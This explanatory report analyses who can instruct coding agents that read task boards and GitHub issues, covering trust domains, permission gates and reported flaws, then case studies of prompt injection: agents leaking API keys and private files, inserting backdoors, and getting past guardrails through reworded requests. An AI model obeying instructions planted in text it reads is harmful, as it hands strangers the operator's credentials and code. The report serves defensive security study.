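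Both variants are meant for trusted environments that the operator controls, but a trusted machine can still receive tickets from strangers. If a builder ran the same design on every open issue of a public GitHub project without checking who may start a run, anyone with a GitHub account could start one.

### Board permissions as powers to instruct

Once an agent reads the board, rights on the board affect a program with credentials as well as the team's paperwork. The table shows what each right does under Symphony's published rules.

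| Right on the board | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Create a task | Supplies a new prompt, and starts a run if the task is in an active state |
| Edit the title or description | Changes the prompt for the next session |
| Comment | Reaches the agent if its workflow has it read comments |
| Label | Enters the record, where a template can vary its instructions by label |
| Move between columns | Starts a run or stops one; a move to "Done" also deletes the working directory |
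| Assign | Has no effect, because the record has no assignee |
| Reorder | Decides who gets the ten slots, if done by changing the priority |
| Link one task as blocking another | Holds back a "Todo" task until the blocker closes or someone removes the link |
| Attach a file | Reaches the agent if it opens attachments |

Some of these effects depend on the workflow. If an operator follows the specification's advice and admits only tasks labelled "agent-ready", anyone who can add that label can start a run. In systems that start an agent when someone assigns it a task, the people who can assign tasks have that power instead.

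Permissions can also combine in ways nobody planned. Suppose a contractor may edit tickets, but only a manager may move them to "Todo". The manager reads a ticket and moves it, but all ten agent slots are busy. While the ticket waits, the contractor rewrites its description. Symphony fills in the template when it starts the agent, so the agent gets text the manager didn't approve. The same can happen if the contractor rewrites the description between two sessions on one task.

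Anyone who can change WORKFLOW.md in the repository can also change the operator's instructions to the agent, and Symphony reloads the file without a restart. The file can contain shell scripts that run before or after each agent, which the specification classes as fully trusted configuration. Editing the file therefore gives more control than editing the board, so protecting the board is not enough if any programmer can merge a change to the file.

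### What board permissions protected before agents

Board permissions mainly kept plans confidential and records tidy. A company might hide a project from contractors because it concerned an unannounced product, or restrict who could close tickets because people closed them by mistake. It was usually sensible to let many people write to the board, because a bad ticket wasted only a few minutes and everyone was saved some trouble when testers and salespeople could file tickets directly.

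The products divide these rights differently. Jira lets administrators grant separate permissions to create, edit, comment on, assign, link and move issues between states, so an operator can withhold the rights that start agent runs and still let people file new reports. Linear's controls are coarser. A guest sees only the teams they belong to but can do most of what a full member can do there, so an operator would have to separate people by team. On a public GitLab project, any logged-in user can normally open an issue, but changing the labels on someone else's issue requires a higher role.

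The three companies have since added agents of their own, and their documentation mostly covers what an agent is allowed to access. In Linear, an administrator installs an agent, people can then mention it or hand it an issue, and a human assignee stays responsible for the issue. Atlassian, which makes Jira, limits its Rovo agents to the permissions of the person using them. GitLab goes furthest, using a composite identity that ties a run to both a service account and the person who started it, and permits an action only if both have the right to take it.

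Composite identity would stop the contractor from borrowing the agent's wider access by starting a run, but it offers less protection against instructions in text the agent reads. If a maintainer starts the agent on an issue where a stranger has commented, the model carries out any of the stranger's instructions it follows with the maintainer's rights. Symphony has no equivalent check on the person behind a ticket. Every ticket in the project gets an agent with whatever credentials the operator supplied, and nothing in the twelve fields would let Symphony restrict those credentials for a particular writer.

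### Queues, webhooks and scheduled jobs

A message queue holds messages that some programs add and others remove. An online shop might put each order on a queue for its warehouse software, which expects an order number and a list of products and rejects anything else. If an agent takes its tasks from a queue, a message can contain any sentence, so any program with permission to add messages can instruct the agent. Companies often give that permission to every internal service that might need it.

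A webhook is a web request that one service sends to another when something happens, such as a customer replying to a support email. The receiver can check a signature to confirm which service sent the request, but the text inside may come from someone else, in this case the customer. A receiver that doesn't verify the sender will accept requests from anyone who learns its address.

Automattic's version of Symphony has a small interface of this kind. An operator can send it a command to work on an existing pull request, with a sentence stating the goal. The same port serves a dashboard with no login. By default, the port accepts connections only from the same machine, which protects a programmer's own laptop reasonably well. On a shared server, any user might be able to reach it. Sepanski rules out running a similar dashboard on a shared machine unless the operator provides a protected connection.

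A scheduled job gets its instructions from whoever can edit its saved prompt and from whoever wrote what it reads. A nightly agent that summarises the day's support emails takes input from every customer who wrote in, although none of them can choose when it runs.

### Working out a trust domain

An agent's trust domain includes everyone who can write to any channel the agent reads. It also includes everyone who can cause an integration (a program that connects two services) to write to one of those channels. People tend to count only the first group because it is the one on the board's member list.

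The calculation is short. Let W(c) be the set of people and programs that can write to channel c, and let I(p) be the set that can cause program p to write something. The starting set, D₀, combines W(c) for every channel the agent reads. Each later step adds whoever stands behind the programs already in the set:

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ ∪ I(p), for every program p in Dₙ

The calculation often takes more than one step, because programs feed other programs, and it ends when a step adds nobody new. For example, a monitoring tool may open a ticket whenever a website crashes and paste in the error message. If that message repeats what a visitor typed into a search box, every visitor to the website belongs in the domain.

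The result is an upper limit on who can steer the agent. Someone who can only choose from a menu can perhaps start a run but can't send the model their own text. An operator can leave that person out of the group that can instruct the agent, as long as the integration passes on nothing else.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's engineering team has a Linear board, and twelve staff and two contractors have accounts on it. The company runs Symphony with the default settings, and the agent can read all the company's code and open pull requests. For simplicity, assume the agent reads only tickets, the code and a workflow file that only the same staff can change.

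At first the trust domain is fourteen people. That number is a little low because it assumes nobody else can use their accounts. If each account independently had a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%.

Then the support manager connects the contact form on the company's website to Linear. Each submission creates a ticket in the engineering project, and she sets new tickets to arrive in "Todo" so nobody overlooks a customer. The form requires an email address but doesn't check who owns it.

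The board's member list now includes the form's account, so D₀ in the calculation is the fourteen people and the form. The next step adds everyone who can make the form write to the board, which is anyone with an email address. With every part of the system working as configured, a stranger can describe a task on the website and, if a slot is free, an agent with access to all the company's code will start on it within about half a minute.

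Small changes to the setup give quite different results:

| Setup | Who can write what the agent reads | Who can start a run |
|---|---|---|
| No form | 14 people | 14 people |
| Form creates tickets in "Todo" | Anyone with an email address | Anyone with an email address |
| Form creates tickets in "Triage", and staff or contractors move them | Anyone with an email address | 14 people |
| As above, but they write a new ticket in their own words | 14 people | 14 people |

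"Triage" is a column outside the active states, so Symphony ignores it. Sending the form's tickets there is an easy improvement, because a person must then look at each one before an agent does. The stranger is still in the trust domain, though, because the employee who moves a ticket passes on the stranger's description unchanged and, if busy, may have read only the title.

Writing a new ticket takes longer but removes the stranger's wording. It works only if the agent can't follow a link back to the original. Someone could still talk an employee into asking for something harmful, which is a problem companies already have.

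Checking the author wouldn't separate one customer from another, because Linear would show the form's account as the creator of every submission. GitLab's Service Desk has the same limitation because it lists a support bot as the author of issues it creates from incoming emails. To filter by the real writer, the company would need the form to record each sender's identity and the orchestrator to check it before starting an agent. An unverified email address would be poor evidence of who sent the request.

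To make this change, the support manager needed permission to add an integration to the board, but no access to Symphony. She may not have known that an agent was reading the board.

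## Who may start an agent run, and how have those checks failed?

Symphony doesn't check who wrote a ticket. That would be too open for a public GitHub project, so companies that offer coding agents for GitHub check the account that starts each run. They usually require write access, the right to change the project's code.

### The usual gate on GitHub

The GitHub Actions service runs programs in response to events in a repository, such as a new issue or a comment. Maintainers keep workflow files in the repository, and each file lists events and the steps to run in response. When one of these events occurs, GitHub creates a job and gives it a payload, a record of the event. The payload includes the actor, which is the account that caused the event. For a new issue, it also includes the title and text as they were when the event occurred.

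The job waits for a free machine. Once it starts, an agent product typically does three things:

1. It looks up the actor's permissions and stops if the actor lacks write access.
2. It builds the prompt, partly from the payload and partly by requesting the current issue and comments from GitHub.
3. It starts the model with the workflow's tools and credentials.

Write access is a sensible threshold because people with it can already change the code, so asking an agent to do it gives them little new power. People with GitHub's lower triage role, who help sort issues, can comment and manage labels but can't change code, so they fail the check.

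The labelling bot's maintainers need an exception to this rule, because without one the bot would ignore nearly every report it is meant to label.

### Current rules in three products

Claude Code Action runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a step in a GitHub workflow. OpenAI offers an action that runs Codex. GitHub has its own agent, Copilot cloud agent, formerly called the coding agent. The rules below come from the *Security* guides to Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions and from GitHub's account of Copilot's risks.

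| Product | Who can start a run by default | Settings that admit others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | People with write access | `allowed_non_write_users` admits named people, or everyone if set to `*`; `allowed_bots` does the same for bots |
| Copilot cloud agent | People with write access | An opt-in setting lets automations respond to events from people without write access |
| Codex action | People with write access | `allow-users` admits named people; `allow-bots` admits trusted GitHub bots; `allow-bot-users` admits other bots by name and doesn't accept `*` |

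Anthropic calls `allowed_non_write_users` a significant security risk and tells operators to use it only in workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling. Anthropic still supported the option in August 2026, when NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.227* listed a fix for workflows that use it. The wildcard for bots is just as broad on a public repository. Anthropic warns that the action doesn't check an allowed bot's permissions, so a stranger's bot could start a run with a prompt the stranger controls.

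OpenAI has become stricter about bots. In an October 2025 version of the *codex action* README, `allow-bots` let GitHub Apps and bot accounts in general skip the check for write access. The newer guide describes the setting as covering GitHub's own trusted bots and has operators list any others. Under the troubleshooting advice in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, an operator can add a blocked service account to these settings. Operators probably often widen gates this way, adding an exception when a run is blocked.

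GitHub also prevents Copilot from reading comments by people without write access. It doesn't promise to filter the issue itself by author, though a stranger may have written it before a maintainer assigned it to Copilot. It does remove hidden text from the issue, such as HTML comments. Operators of Claude Code Action can also restrict comments to chosen authors, but they have to set up the list of authors themselves.

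An operator can also lose the permission check by choosing a different component. Anthropic's lower-level claude-code-base-action, for example, runs Claude Code without checking the permissions of whoever triggered it. Other projects write their own conditions. OpenWrt, which makes router software, has a workflow called *Claude Code Review* that lets a comment start a review only if GitHub lists the commenter as an owner, member or collaborator. A note in the file equates this with write access, but a collaborator may have only the triage role, which lacks write access. The action that the workflow calls may still reject such a collaborator through its own check.

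### Accounts whose names ended in "[bot]"

Claude Code Action has two modes. In tag mode, a person calls on Claude, for instance by writing "@claude" in a comment. In agent mode, the workflow supplies a fixed prompt, as the labelling bot's workflow does. Both modes relied on a function that checked whether the actor had write access. However, if the actor's name ended in "[bot]", the function approved the actor without checking its access.

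The suffix marks a GitHub App, an account for a program. The shortcut makes sense if maintainers have installed every App that acts in their repository. But anyone can register an App, and an App can open issues in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. The security researcher RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, described how an outsider could use this:

1. Change: the attacker registers an App, installs it on a repository of their own, and uses it to open an issue in the target repository.
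2. Check: the App's name ends in "[bot]", so the function approves it.
3. Use: the agent reads the attacker's issue while holding the target's credentials.

Here the function checked a name when it should have checked a permission, so the attacker could prepare before the check and did not need to change anything afterwards.

Tag mode had a second check that looked up the account's type on GitHub and accepted only ordinary user accounts. Agent mode, which runs without anyone calling on Claude, had weaker protection because it lacked this check.

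The gap was serious because an attacker could use it to obtain credentials. Anthropic lists read and write access to code, issues and pull requests among the permissions the action relies on, and RyotaK got an agent to disclose credentials that an attacker could exchange for a token with this access. Anthropic ran a similar agent-mode workflow on the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action itself and reached every project that used it. According to The Hacker News, RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in test repositories, and there is no public sign that anyone used it against a live target.

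RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it within four days by adding tag mode's second check to agent mode, a change released in version 1.0.30. RyotaK gives 1.0.94 as the version that fixes all the problems in the report, including unsafe example settings and the editing flaw described below. Anthropic rated the set 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale for software flaws, on which 7.0 to 8.9 is high.

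The public pull request, *fix: add checkHumanActor to agent mode* (2026), describes the change more modestly, as a way to stop loops in which Claude's code pushes start Claude again. Within days, the change broke the AI code review of a Linux kernel project. Ihor Solodrai, one of the project's developers, wrote that the project had unknowingly relied on the bug, and restored the reviews by listing the bots it wanted to allow.

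Such a list keeps out unknown Apps, but a trusted bot may still pass on text written by a stranger. A reviewer of the change suggested Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates to a project's dependencies, as examples of bots to allow. One Dependabot update from January 2026 reproduces release notes from seven other projects, so the people who write those notes supply text to any agent that reviews the update.

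### Edits between the trigger and the reading

A correct check can still fail if something changes before the program acts on the result. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In a classic case, a program confirms that a user may write to a file, and the user swaps in a different file before the program opens it.

On GitHub, the event fixes who the actor is, but the agent may read the issue's text only after the job has found a machine and started. RyotaK described an attack in that interval:

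1. Check: a maintainer opens an issue that mentions Claude. The payload names the maintainer as the actor, so the run qualifies.
2. Change: while the job is waiting or starting, the attacker edits the issue.
3. Use: the harness fetches the issue and puts the attacker's version into the prompt, still under the maintainer's name.

The attacker needs permission to edit the maintainer's issue. RyotaK showed how an outsider could get that permission from one workflow and use it to attack another. Anthropic's example labelling workflow let anyone start a run and held a token with permission to write issues. Anthropic's guide treated this permission as narrow, but it covers every issue in the repository, including the maintainers' own. An outsider who extracted the token from a labelling run could wait for a maintainer to call on Claude and then edit the issue. Making an exception to the access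 check for a harmless task would thus have weakened the check on a workflow that could change code.

A stranger can edit their own issue without a stolen token. Suppose a stranger reports a crash, and a maintainer reads the report and comments asking Claude to fix it. If the harness fetches the live issue, the stranger can rewrite the report between the comment and the fetch, and the agent will receive text the maintainer never saw. The contractor who rewrote a ticket while it waited for a Symphony agent used the same gap, which could last for hours on a busy board. The gap may be much shorter on GitHub, but a script can watch for the maintainer's comment and edit the report immediately.

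Anthropic closed the gap one kind of text at a time. A change recorded in *Claude Code Action* set a cutoff at the time of the trigger, so the harness kept only comments that had reached their final state by then. Another change in *Claude Code Action* made the harness use the title in the payload instead of fetching it later. Anthropic's *Releases* place this change in version 1.0.29. Version 1.0.45 did the same for the issue's main text, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code-action v1.0.45*. Anthropic didn't extend the cutoff to pull request reviews and comments on particular lines of code until June 2026, as OCDevel's *Label-Driven Runs* (2026) reports.

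The harness needs both methods because the payload doesn't contain the whole discussion. When someone comments on an issue, the payload includes the new comment and the issue, but the harness has to fetch the older comments. It can check those only by comparing their times with the trigger's, so the protection depends on having the right time for the trigger.

### How a triage collaborator moved the cutoff

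In August 2026 Anthropic confirmed a flaw in how the action determined that time. Amartya Jha of the security company CodeAnt describes it in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*. The flaw affected workflows that a maintainer starts by applying a label such as "claude" to an issue.

For these events, version 1.0.185 checked the permissions of the actor in the payload but didn't take the time from the same event. It fetched the issue's history and looked for events in which someone had applied a label of that name. It then used the newest one, whoever had caused it. If E is the set of those events and t(e) is the time of each, the cutoff was:

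T = max t(e), for e in E

The prompt included comments that were created and last edited no later than the most recent time the label was applied. The correct cutoff is the time of the event that passed the permission check. These times differ if someone applies the label again, which a collaborator with the triage role can do.

Jha tested the flaw with this sequence:

| Time | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
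| 09:59 | | The issue already contains a maintainer's task |
| 10:01 | Check | The maintainer applies the label, and the run qualifies |
| 10:02 | Change | A triage collaborator posts a comment |
| 10:03 | Change | The collaborator removes the label and applies it again |
| Later | Use | The maintainer's run sets its cutoff at 10:03 and includes the comment |

Applying the label doesn't let the collaborator start a run that changes code, because the collaborator fails the permission check. It only moves the cutoff for the maintainer's run.

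In the test, the maintainer asked the agent to copy the latest release-approval value from the issue's discussion into a file and push the file to the repository. The collaborator's comment supplied a value but contained no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions from outside authors would not have helped.

Jha varied one condition at a time. The comment reached the prompt, and the run pushed the file, only when the same label was used a second time. With no second label, or a different one, the cutoff stayed at 10:01 and the run created no file. The same happened when the test required the event in the history to come from the same actor as the event in the payload. Each result held in three runs. The tests used the action's real code with a local stand-in for the model service. They show that the comment reaches the prompt and that the run has the tools to act on it, but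 they don't measure how often a live model would act on it.

Anthropic rated this flaw 7.5. To exploit it, an attacker needs a collaborator's role, a workflow that starts on a label, and a task whose result depends on the comments. The attacker must also reapply the label before the run looks up the history. This is much harder than exploiting the bot bypass, which was open to anyone who could register an App. The two scores are close partly because Anthropic gave this flaw the highest ratings for impact on the affected system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug*, CodeAnt's other account of the finding, reports no confirmed fixed version as of 24 August 2026.

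### Approving a person and approving a text

Even a gate without these bugs would test only one fact about a run. If W is the set of accounts with write access, the gate tests:

actor(event) ∈ W

To know that only people with write access could instruct the agent, an operator would need to know that one of them had written each piece of text in the prompt or approved it in the version the agent reads. A maintainer who starts Claude on a stranger's issue passes the check on who may start a run. But unless the maintainer has read the whole issue and meant the agent to follow it, nobody with authority has approved its instructions. OCDevel makes the same point about labels, which control who can start the run but not who wrote the issue.

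This gap doesn't depend on edits or timing, and an attacker can sometimes exploit it without fooling a model. Debian's *CVE-2026-47751* records a flaw in how Claude Code Action handled pull requests. The action loaded the proposed code, including a configuration file that can name programs to start alongside Claude. An outsider could include such a file in a pull request, and when a maintainer asked Claude to look at the pull request, the action started the outsider's program with access to the workflow's secrets. The maintainer was allowed to start the run but had not approved the file or the program.

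Tenable (2026), a security company, reported a flaw of this kind in February. A bot at HackerOne, the service that received the report, first classed it as a configuration issue rather than a vulnerability, and Tenable objected. Tenable's view fits the situation better. A maintainer who asks for a review wants the outsider's files examined before anything runs them, so permission to start a run does not cover everything the run loads. Anthropic has since changed the action to restore its configuration from the project's own branch. Debian lists the fixed version as 1.0.74, while Tenable lists it as 1.0.78.

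### What the remedies leave open

A snapshot is a fixed copy of the text, taken when a maintainer approves the run. Later edits can't change what the agent reads, but the maintainer may still approve the run without reading the copy. Some of the text may not be visible on the page. GitHub and Anthropic remove some kinds of hidden text, but Anthropic expects people to find new ways around its filters and advises maintainers to review the raw content.

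A snapshot also covers only the text the harness puts into it. In the labelling workflow that RyotaK examined, the prompt contained the issue's number, and the model fetched the text with a tool. A copy of the original text in the payload would not protect that run unless the tool returned the same copy. The same applies to linked pages and to old issues that a search returns. To cover them, the operator would have to freeze everything the agent might read or apply the cutoff inside each tool.

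Ignoring later edits can cause problems for honest users. If a maintainer notices a mistake in the task just after starting the run, correcting the issue won't correct the prompt. With a cutoff, an edited comment is left out entirely. If a colleague had warned in a comment that the agent must not touch the login code, then fixed a typo in that comment just after the trigger, the run would proceed without the warning. The harness could avoid this by using a copy of the original comment, but only if it had stored one before the edit.

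For the triage flaw, Jha recommends carrying a single event identifier from the permission check through to the prompt. The run would then have no need to work out which event started it. If GitHub supplies no such identifier, Jha suggests several substitutes:

- The harness can require the event in the history to have the same actor as the event in the payload. This stops the triage collaborator, but if the maintainer applies the label twice, a comment posted in between can still get in.
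- It can ignore events later than the job's arrival. This leaves the short interval between the maintainer's action and that arrival.
- It can refuse to run if more than one event fits. This is safe for the code, but a triage collaborator could block runs by applying the label again.

Filtering by author comes closer to the stronger condition because it checks who wrote each comment as well as who started the run. But it also removes information the agent may need. The person who knows how to reproduce a crash is often a stranger, and without their comments the agent may have to guess. A maintainer can copy the useful part into their own comment, which passes the filter, but this takes some work. The filter also lets through a stranger's words when an approved account posts them, such as when a bot copies release notes.

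None of these remedies makes the labelling bot's input safe, because the bot has to read strangers' reports without anyone approving them first. RyotaK advises against opening Claude Code Action to everyone, even in workflows with no obvious way to send data out. The advice came after Anthropic had received about 50 separate reports of ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Maintainers who still open the action to everyone have to assume that hostile text will reach the model, and restrict the run's tools and secrets.

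## What have outsiders achieved by writing text that an agent reads?

Cline, the company that makes the Cline coding agent, took the risk that RyotaK warns against. In December 2025 it opened Claude Code Action to every GitHub user so that Claude could sort incoming bug reports, much as the labelling bot does. In February 2026 an intruder published an unauthorised version of Cline's software. This is the best-documented real attack of its kind, as most of the other well-known cases are demonstrations by security researchers.

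### From an issue title to a published package

Cline added the workflow on 21 December, according to Saoud Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company's own account. The workflow accepted issues from anyone and gave Claude the Bash tool, which runs shell commands. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* adds that Claude had tools for writing and editing files. An outsider could therefore put instructions in an issue's title and get Claude to run commands on the runner, the temporary machine GitHub provides for a job.

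The triage job's GitHub token could read the code and write issues but couldn't change the code. This would have limited the damage to the issue tracker if the job hadn't shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. GitHub workflows can save files in a cache for later jobs, so an attacker who could run commands in the triage job could replace the saved files with altered ones. The next nightly job would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

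Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found this route and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. The nightly jobs held three publishing credentials, two for catalogues of editor extensions and one for npm, the registry programmers use to install JavaScript packages. Khan wrote in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could have compromised Cline's production releases and sent malware to millions of developers.

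Cline didn't act on the report until 9 February, 39 days later, when Khan published the flaw. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within half an hour and began replacing the credentials. It replaced the two extension tokens correctly but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked npm's page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, and didn't notice that the exposed one still worked.

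At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes from the previous release were the version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. By 11:23 Cline had published a clean version and revoked the token, so the bad release was current for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which quotes a blog post by grith.ai, gives about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be lower, because one machine can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too.

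Rizwan calls OpenClaw a legitimate project that poses no security risk and says the release contained no malicious code. The grith.ai post emphasises that OpenClaw is an agent with full system access and that nobody had agreed to install it. Both descriptions can be accurate, but Cline's users were lucky that the intruder did nothing worse, because the same token could have been used to publish any program.

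The public evidence is weaker on how the intruder got the token. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. But the vulnerable workflows were removed within half an hour of the disclosure, so if the intruder used Khan's route, they must have taken the token before then and waited. Rizwan credits Khan with spotting signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, which fits a theft through the cache. The post-mortem doesn't identify a malicious issue, though, and the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, says only that the actor "reportedly exploited" prompt injection. An issue title is the most likely starting point, but nobody has published the issue.

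Only the first step of the attack needed a language model. As Rizwan notes, cache tampering and stolen publishing tokens are old problems. Replacing the token correctly on 9 February would have prevented the release even if the injection had worked. Cline has since removed AI triage, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and switched npm publishing to a method that doesn't use a long-lived token.

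### Stealing keys through comments

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack, found with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, on three agents that run in GitHub workflows. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the agent reads a pull request or issue as part of its task and uses its tools in response to the text. The attack was a demonstration that targeted the API keys and access tokens of the project running the agent.

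In one test, Guan put an instruction in a pull request title, and Anthropic's agent posted its own API key as a comment, according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. Across the three products, an attacker could put instructions in pull request titles, issue bodies or comments. The agents could then leak secrets in a pull request comment, an issue comment or a commit, according to VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*.

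The name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the term for the channel through which an attacker directs hijacked machines. Attackers usually need their own server for this, but in this attack GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen keys, as Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains. Blocking all traffic except to GitHub would not have stopped the theft, because posting comments there was part of the agents' work.

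A GitHub default limits the pull request version. Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the project, and by default GitHub doesn't pass the project's secrets to workflows that these pull requests start. A project is exposed if it uses a trigger that does pass them. The default doesn't cover issues, which is where the Cline flaw was.

Anthropic had built a defence against this kind of theft into Claude Code Action. When a workflow admits people without write access, the action removes credentials from the environment of any Bash command Claude runs and isolates the command from the rest of the machine. In June 2026 Microsoft reported that this defence didn't cover the file-reading tool. The tool ran inside Claude Code's main process, where the isolation didn't apply, so it could read that process's settings, including the Anthropic API key.

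Microsoft's researchers demonstrated this in a lab workflow that was open to outsiders and had the protection switched on. Claude tends to refuse to disclose a key, and GitHub hides text that matches the format of known credentials. The researchers' prompt got past both of these further defences by disguising the purpose of the request and the form of the key. Depending on the workflow's settings, an attacker could then collect the key from a web request, a comment or the job's log. Anyone can read a public project's workflow files, so an attacker could check in advance which of these would work.

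Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that blocks reads of those files. The fix removed one thing that a misled Claude could reach, but it did not make Claude harder to mislead.

### Private files in a public comment

In July 2026 Sasi Levi of Noma Security described an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets teams write automations in ordinary language for an agent to carry out. The workflow in Levi's *GitLost* started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It also had read access to other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

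Levi's team opened an issue in a public repository, worded as a plausible request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched one README from a public repository and another from a private one, then posted both in a public comment. This too was a demonstration, run on Levi's own repositories, and the leaked file had little value. But the agent could read private repositories generally, where a real organisation would keep more valuable files.

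Levi calls the attacker "unauthenticated", which is slightly too strong, because opening an issue on GitHub requires an account. However, the attacker needed no rights in the organisation. Because the issue was assigned automatically, nobody had to look at it before the agent did, as with the contact form on the Linear board.

GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent this leak, but Levi got past them by trying variations of the request until the model complied, much like the attackers in Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' audit. Still, no wording could have produced the leak if the operator had not chosen to give the agent access to the organisation's private repositories. An agent that answers issues in one public repository rarely needs that access.

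### An issue that a developer opens

RoguePilot, which the security company Orca Security disclosed in February 2026, worked through GitHub Codespaces rather than an automated workflow. Codespaces gives a developer a ready-made programming environment in the cloud, with Copilot built in. When a developer opened a Codespace from an issue, Copilot immediately received the issue's description as a prompt, so anyone who could write an issue could write the first prompt of somebody else's session. An attacker could hide the instructions from the developer in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display on the page.

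The target was a token that each Codespace contains, usually with permission to read and change the repository. Copilot's file tools could work only inside the project's folder, and the token was outside it. Orca's researchers got around this with a pull request that contained a link to the token's file. When Copilot loaded the pull request, the link appeared inside the project's folder, and the restriction didn't check where it led. The attack then sent the token out through an editor feature that automatically downloads certain web addresses it finds in files. With the token, an attacker could take over the repository.

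One of the researchers had already helped find a way to exploit the same editor feature in Cursor, an AI code editor, and Cursor responded by turning it off by default. Codespaces still had it on. Orca reports that GitHub responded promptly and worked with Orca's researchers on the fix. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has since patched the flaw.

Orca recommends that vendors stop passing issue text to an agent automatically and prevent file access from following links out of the project's folder. A check on who may start the agent would not have helped, because the developer was allowed to open a Codespace.

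### Planting code instead of taking secrets

An attacker can also use an agent to insert malicious code into a project. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (August 2025) demonstrated this on a small web application the company wrote for the test. A stranger opens a helpful-looking issue, and a maintainer assigns it to Copilot. Copilot writes the requested fix along with a backdoor, a hidden way in for the attacker. The code reaches the project only if the maintainer merges the pull request, so the attack relies on the maintainer missing the backdoor in review.

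Microsoft saw someone try a similar approach outside the laboratory. Its researchers had started their work on Claude Code Action after noticing injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' agents. One attempt targeted a fork of a major open-source documentation project, where a bot tried to resolve every new issue using three tools that let it search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. An issue that looked like a request for diagnostic features led the bot to insert invisible HTML into a documentation page and propose the change. If a maintainer had merged it, the page would have run the attacker's code in visitors' browsers and sent off their session tokens, which keep people logged in.

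This case falls between a demonstration and an attack. The bot and its pull request were real, and Microsoft didn't set them up. But Microsoft reports no victims, and it believes the person was using the fork to test which instructions worked before either disclosing or exploiting them.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could write | What read the text | What the agent could do | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
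| Cline (real attack) | Anyone with a GitHub account | Triage bot, on each new issue | Run commands, read code, write issues | Shared cache to the release job, then npm |
| Comment and Control (demonstration) | Anyone able to open a pull request or issue, or to comment | Agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub | Reach the job's keys, post on GitHub | Comment or commit |
| Claude Code Action (lab test by Microsoft) | Anyone, if the workflow admits outsiders | Claude, in a GitHub workflow | Read files, including its own process's key | Web request, comment or log |
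| GitLost (demonstration) | Anyone with a GitHub account | Agent started by an assignment | Read private repositories, post comments | Public comment |
| RoguePilot (demonstration) | Anyone with a GitHub account | Copilot, when a developer opened the issue in a Codespace | Run commands, read and write project files | Web address that the editor fetched |
| Copilot backdoor (demonstration by Trail of Bits) | Anyone with a GitHub account | Copilot, once a maintainer assigned the issue | Write code, open pull requests | Pull request |
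| Documentation fork (observed activity) | Anyone who could open an issue | Bot that tried to resolve issues | Read files, open pull requests | Pull request |

All of these cases come from GitHub, where public projects display their issues, workflow settings and often their logs, so researchers can find and describe attacks. A company's support tickets are private, and so is whatever an agent does with them, so the absence of support desks and customer forms from these cases doesn't show that they are safer.

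Attackers usually got data out through an ordinary feature of the product, and only RoguePilot required an obscure one. In GitLost, the agent leaked the file with the same comment tool it used to answer all other issues.

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which a workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The five cases that involved stolen data had all three. In the documentation fork, the bot read strangers' text and could open pull requests, but Microsoft doesn't mention any secret it could reach. Unless the repository itself counts as a sensitive system, the bot satisfied the rule and still proposed a malicious change. The rule works better against theft than against sabotage, which a person has to catch in review.

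### Attacks that need no model

On 1 September 2026 someone posted malicious text, hidden in HTML comments as in RoguePilot, to well-known GitHub projects, including some run by Google, Homebrew and GitHub. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's report on the campaign, which Nakibly and Babo discovered while studying prompt injection. They counted 83 issues, pull requests and comments from 74 accounts in 61 repositories, all posted within 45 minutes.

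The hidden text consisted of shell commands and was not addressed to an AI model. Many workflows include details of an event, such as an issue's title, in a script. GitHub can insert the title before the shell runs the script, so a command in the title can become part of the program. The commands in this campaign tried to collect the job's environment variables, which often include access tokens, and send them to the attacker's server.

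In two cases, Nakibly and Babo found evidence in workflow logs that the commands ran. They can't say whether the attacker gained write access or changed any code. Many of the accounts had normal development histories, which suggests that the attacker stole them. The researchers suspect a single person was behind the campaign.

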